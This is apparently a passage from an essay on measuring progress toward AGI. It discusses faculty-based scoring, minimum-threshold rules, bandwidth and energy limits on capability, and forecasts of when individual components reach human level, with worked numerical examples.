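Google DeepMind's framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) scores ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning, memory and reasoning, without combining the scores into a total. AI systems and a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school would do the same tasks. Each faculty's score would be the percentage of people the system outperforms, which puts very different abilities on a common scale.

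Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the human median on any faculty as a significant weakness. They think a system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. This is a minimum rule, since the lowest score determines whether a system passes. If people's results on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, one in 11 would be. Most people would therefore fail in either case, even though the threshold for each faculty is only the human median.

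The framework suits the bandwidth question better than a single total does. One of its ten faculties is producing output, including text, speech and movement. Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a separate faculty, because it also depends on hardware and network connections, but they recommend measuring it across all the tasks. A tester could therefore draw one profile with a one-minute time limit and another with a six-hour limit. Scores on components that need a high input or output rate should fall most under the shorter limit, though slow computation could also lower them.

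Other recent proposals divide intelligence into different components. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) scores five broad domains at 0, 0.5 or 1 each and puts sensing and movement in a separate term. On a scale this coarse, a small improvement could look like a sudden threshold. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reduces the ten components of Hendrycks and colleagues to two, roughly acquired knowledge and fluid thinking, and assigns vision and hearing to neither. Better eyesight would then leave both scores unchanged unless it also improved knowledge or fluid thinking.

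Fixing the list of components in advance at least prevents people from dropping one after a system has failed it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with doing this, since psychologists had settled the structure before anyone used it to judge AI. But it adds that the tests, weights and pass mark were chosen later and need to be disclosed.

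Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, use only two scores, both measured in bits per joule of energy. One is how much an agent learns about the structure of its environment. The other is its empowerment, or how much its actions can determine what its sensors later register. They describe the pair as an efficiency report, not a universal intelligence score.

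Learning and control may have to share the same energy. Suppose a robot has 100 joules and uses two joules for each bit it learns and five for each bit of control. If it uses 10 bits of control, it has enough energy left to learn 25 bits. With 20 bits of control, it has no energy left for learning. In such a robot, a wider acting channel could reduce learning even if the sensors stayed the same.

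In theory, a machine that reuses its memory at room temperature could learn up to about 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits per joule of heat. Real hardware is so far from this limit that better engineering could improve both scores at once. Bits per joule don't measure speed, and the most energy-efficient computation is extremely slow, so Takahashi and Hayashi recommend reporting the time taken as well.

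### Different dates for different components

The rule for combining components also affects when a threshold is reached. If every component has to be good enough, the threshold is reached only when the last one is. An average can reach its target earlier, while a weak component is still far behind.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) based a forecast on the seven components where they thought the models still lost many points. They expected ordinary research and engineering to deal with vision, hearing, speed, working memory, memory retrieval and on-the-spot reasoning. Only memory storage seemed to them to need a breakthrough, one they compared in size to the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with a total above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

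With a threshold of 95%, even a system with full marks on the other nine components would need more than half marks for memory storage, so the breakthrough is necessary. If all seven components had to succeed independently, each would need about a 91% chance for the combined chance to be 50%. But they aren't independent, because the same companies work on all of them with the same computers, so the individual chances could be somewhat lower and still give a 50% combined chance.

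The blog post *Continual Learning* argues that such forecasts are impossible for memory storage. Other abilities have a trend that forecasters can extend, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on this one. Those scores are a good reason for wide uncertainty, but they don't prove that there was no progress, because a test may give zero to any ability below the minimum it can measure. For example, timing children over a mile wouldn't show that toddlers who can't finish are improving every week.

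Each component's date also depends on whichever of its inputs grows most slowly. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, apply this idea to AI systems that help to improve themselves. Their limit on the growth of capability *I* is

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \le \Phi(I)\,\min\{\phi_{power},\, \phi_{io},\, \phi_{mem}\}$$

Φ(*I*) represents how much existing capability speeds up further improvement. The three terms inside the minimum are the rates of improvement that a computing facility's power supply, input-output connections and memory connections can support.

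The minimum resembles Mohanty's formula, but it limits how fast capability grows rather than how high it can go. If Φ(*I*) is proportional to *I* and the three rates stay constant, capability can double every year forever. The cap then rules out infinite capability by a finite date, the kind of singularity Jafari and colleagues study. If Φ(*I*) grows as the square of *I*, the cap doesn't rule out this kind of singularity.

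The scale they recommend does have a maximum, but for a different reason. It measures how close a system's errors on a fixed set of tests are to the lowest possible errors. A system that reaches the lowest possible error on every test can't score any higher, however fast its connections are, so this maximum comes from the tests and isn't evidence about bandwidth.

An input can be plentiful now and still become the limit later. Suppose a facility has ten times as much power as its data connections can use. If the connections improve by 50% a year and the power supply by 15%, power will be the tighter limit in less than nine years. Jafari and colleagues combine all task scores into one capability before applying their cap. Applying the same reasoning to each component separately gives several dates. For example, progress in mathematics might depend mainly on computing, and progress in household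 robotics on hours of recorded movement.

### Learning at the pace of the world

Some of the slowest inputs may come from outside the data centre. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems can't become broadly superintelligent just by automating AI research, because they get good at what they can practise, and they can practise most work only by taking part in the economy.

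Reed expects coding to come first because a program is itself text, so the training data contains the actual work. For most other jobs, the data contains only descriptions and advice. He compares learning a job from these to training a chess program on commentary without any games. The recent results in mathematics fit his account, since a proof is also text and a computer can check it.

Reed argues that more efficient learning wouldn't solve this, because for many tasks the relevant data doesn't exist yet. Simulations have a similar problem, because an AI can't easily tell whether it has improved at a job if its only evidence is a test it doesn't know is accurate. Reed notes that even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. Customers may reveal their preferences only when they choose between real products.

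He gives a similar answer to the idea that researchers could first develop a system that learns very quickly and then release it. To choose the best learning method, they would need varied real problems on which to test the candidates.

Reed's argument is about a limit on useful feedback, which a faster channel may not raise. A company that changes its prices once a quarter sees four outcomes a year, even if each sales report contains a billion bits. But Reed may underestimate how much skills transfer. Figure's robot, for example, did far better in unfamiliar homes after training on recordings of human activity. Companies can also collect experience in parallel, although, as with the apple breeder's extra seedlings, this gives them more results without speeding any up.

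Reed still expects superintelligence eventually. If he is right, its components will arrive over a longer period than in forecasts of a sudden jump, and the most easily checked ones will arrive first.

### Weak links and whole tasks

There is still a case for a single threshold, because components depend on one another and one weak component can impair the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine whose power depends on its worst part. Fourati cites research on children suggesting that slow processing and limited working memory hold back reasoning.

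Suppose a robot has to see a mug, plan a path to it and grasp it. If the chances of success are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the robot will bring back the mug 8% of the time. Perfect planning would raise this only to 9%, whereas a grasp that works half the time would raise it to about 40%. If the grasp fails because the output channel is slow, that channel limits the whole task.

But this gives a threshold for the task and not for intelligence. If a task needs several components, and each gets better or stays the same as the rate rises, the lowest sufficient rate for the task is

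$$R_{task} = \max_i R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the rate at which component *i* becomes good enough. In the invented table, a task that needs only a planning score of 0.75 is possible at 10 bits per second. One that also needs full control and a perception score of 0.7 is possible at 100. If a task needs perception of 0.85 and abstraction of 0.65, none of the three rates will do, because abstraction gets worse as perception improves.

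A single threshold would be a good approximation if nearly every important task depended on the same slow connection. That is plausible for a robot with one slow radio link, since every physical task must use it, but less plausible for AI systems in general, because some tasks they can do, such as proving theorems, require no physical movement.

Weak perception can also make reasoning look worse than it is. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on an IQ test of visual puzzles when they received text descriptions instead of pictures. Enlarging the puzzles in the ARC-AGI test also lowered models' scores, although the logic stayed the same. The components are therefore connected, but text descriptions can compensate for weak perception by letting models use reasoning they already have.

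### Substitutes for a faster channel

Text descriptions are one of many substitutes for input that a system can't handle or doesn't receive. Prediction and compression can also move a threshold a long way, but the system still can't do the task if it lacks a necessary fact that it can't predict.

Tools can also replace missing components, but this sometimes requires a higher input rate. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds such as giving a model a very long context because it has no long-term memory. Suppose an assistant has to reread 100,000 tokens of notes at the start of every session. This takes under two minutes at 1,000 tokens per second, but nearly three hours at 10 tokens per second. An assistant that remembered the notes could start immediately at either rate. Weak memory can therefore create an input threshold for a task that otherwise wouldn't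 have one.

Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds give a false impression of general ability. That criticism is fair if the aim is to find out which components a system has, but the tools should count if the question is whether it can do a job through a given channel. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, but they point out that when a model looks up historical facts on the internet, the test measures how well it searches rather than how much it remembers. They recommend giving the same tools to the people in the comparison group.

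Parallel copies can raise the total input rate, because each copy can have its own channel. A thousand drones with 56-pixel cameras receive a thousand times as many pixels as one drone, so together they could reach the input rate needed to map a forest that would take one drone years. But they can't read a small road sign that only one of them passes, because that drone's input rate is still too low. Adding drones also doesn't make any single drone react faster to a gust of wind.
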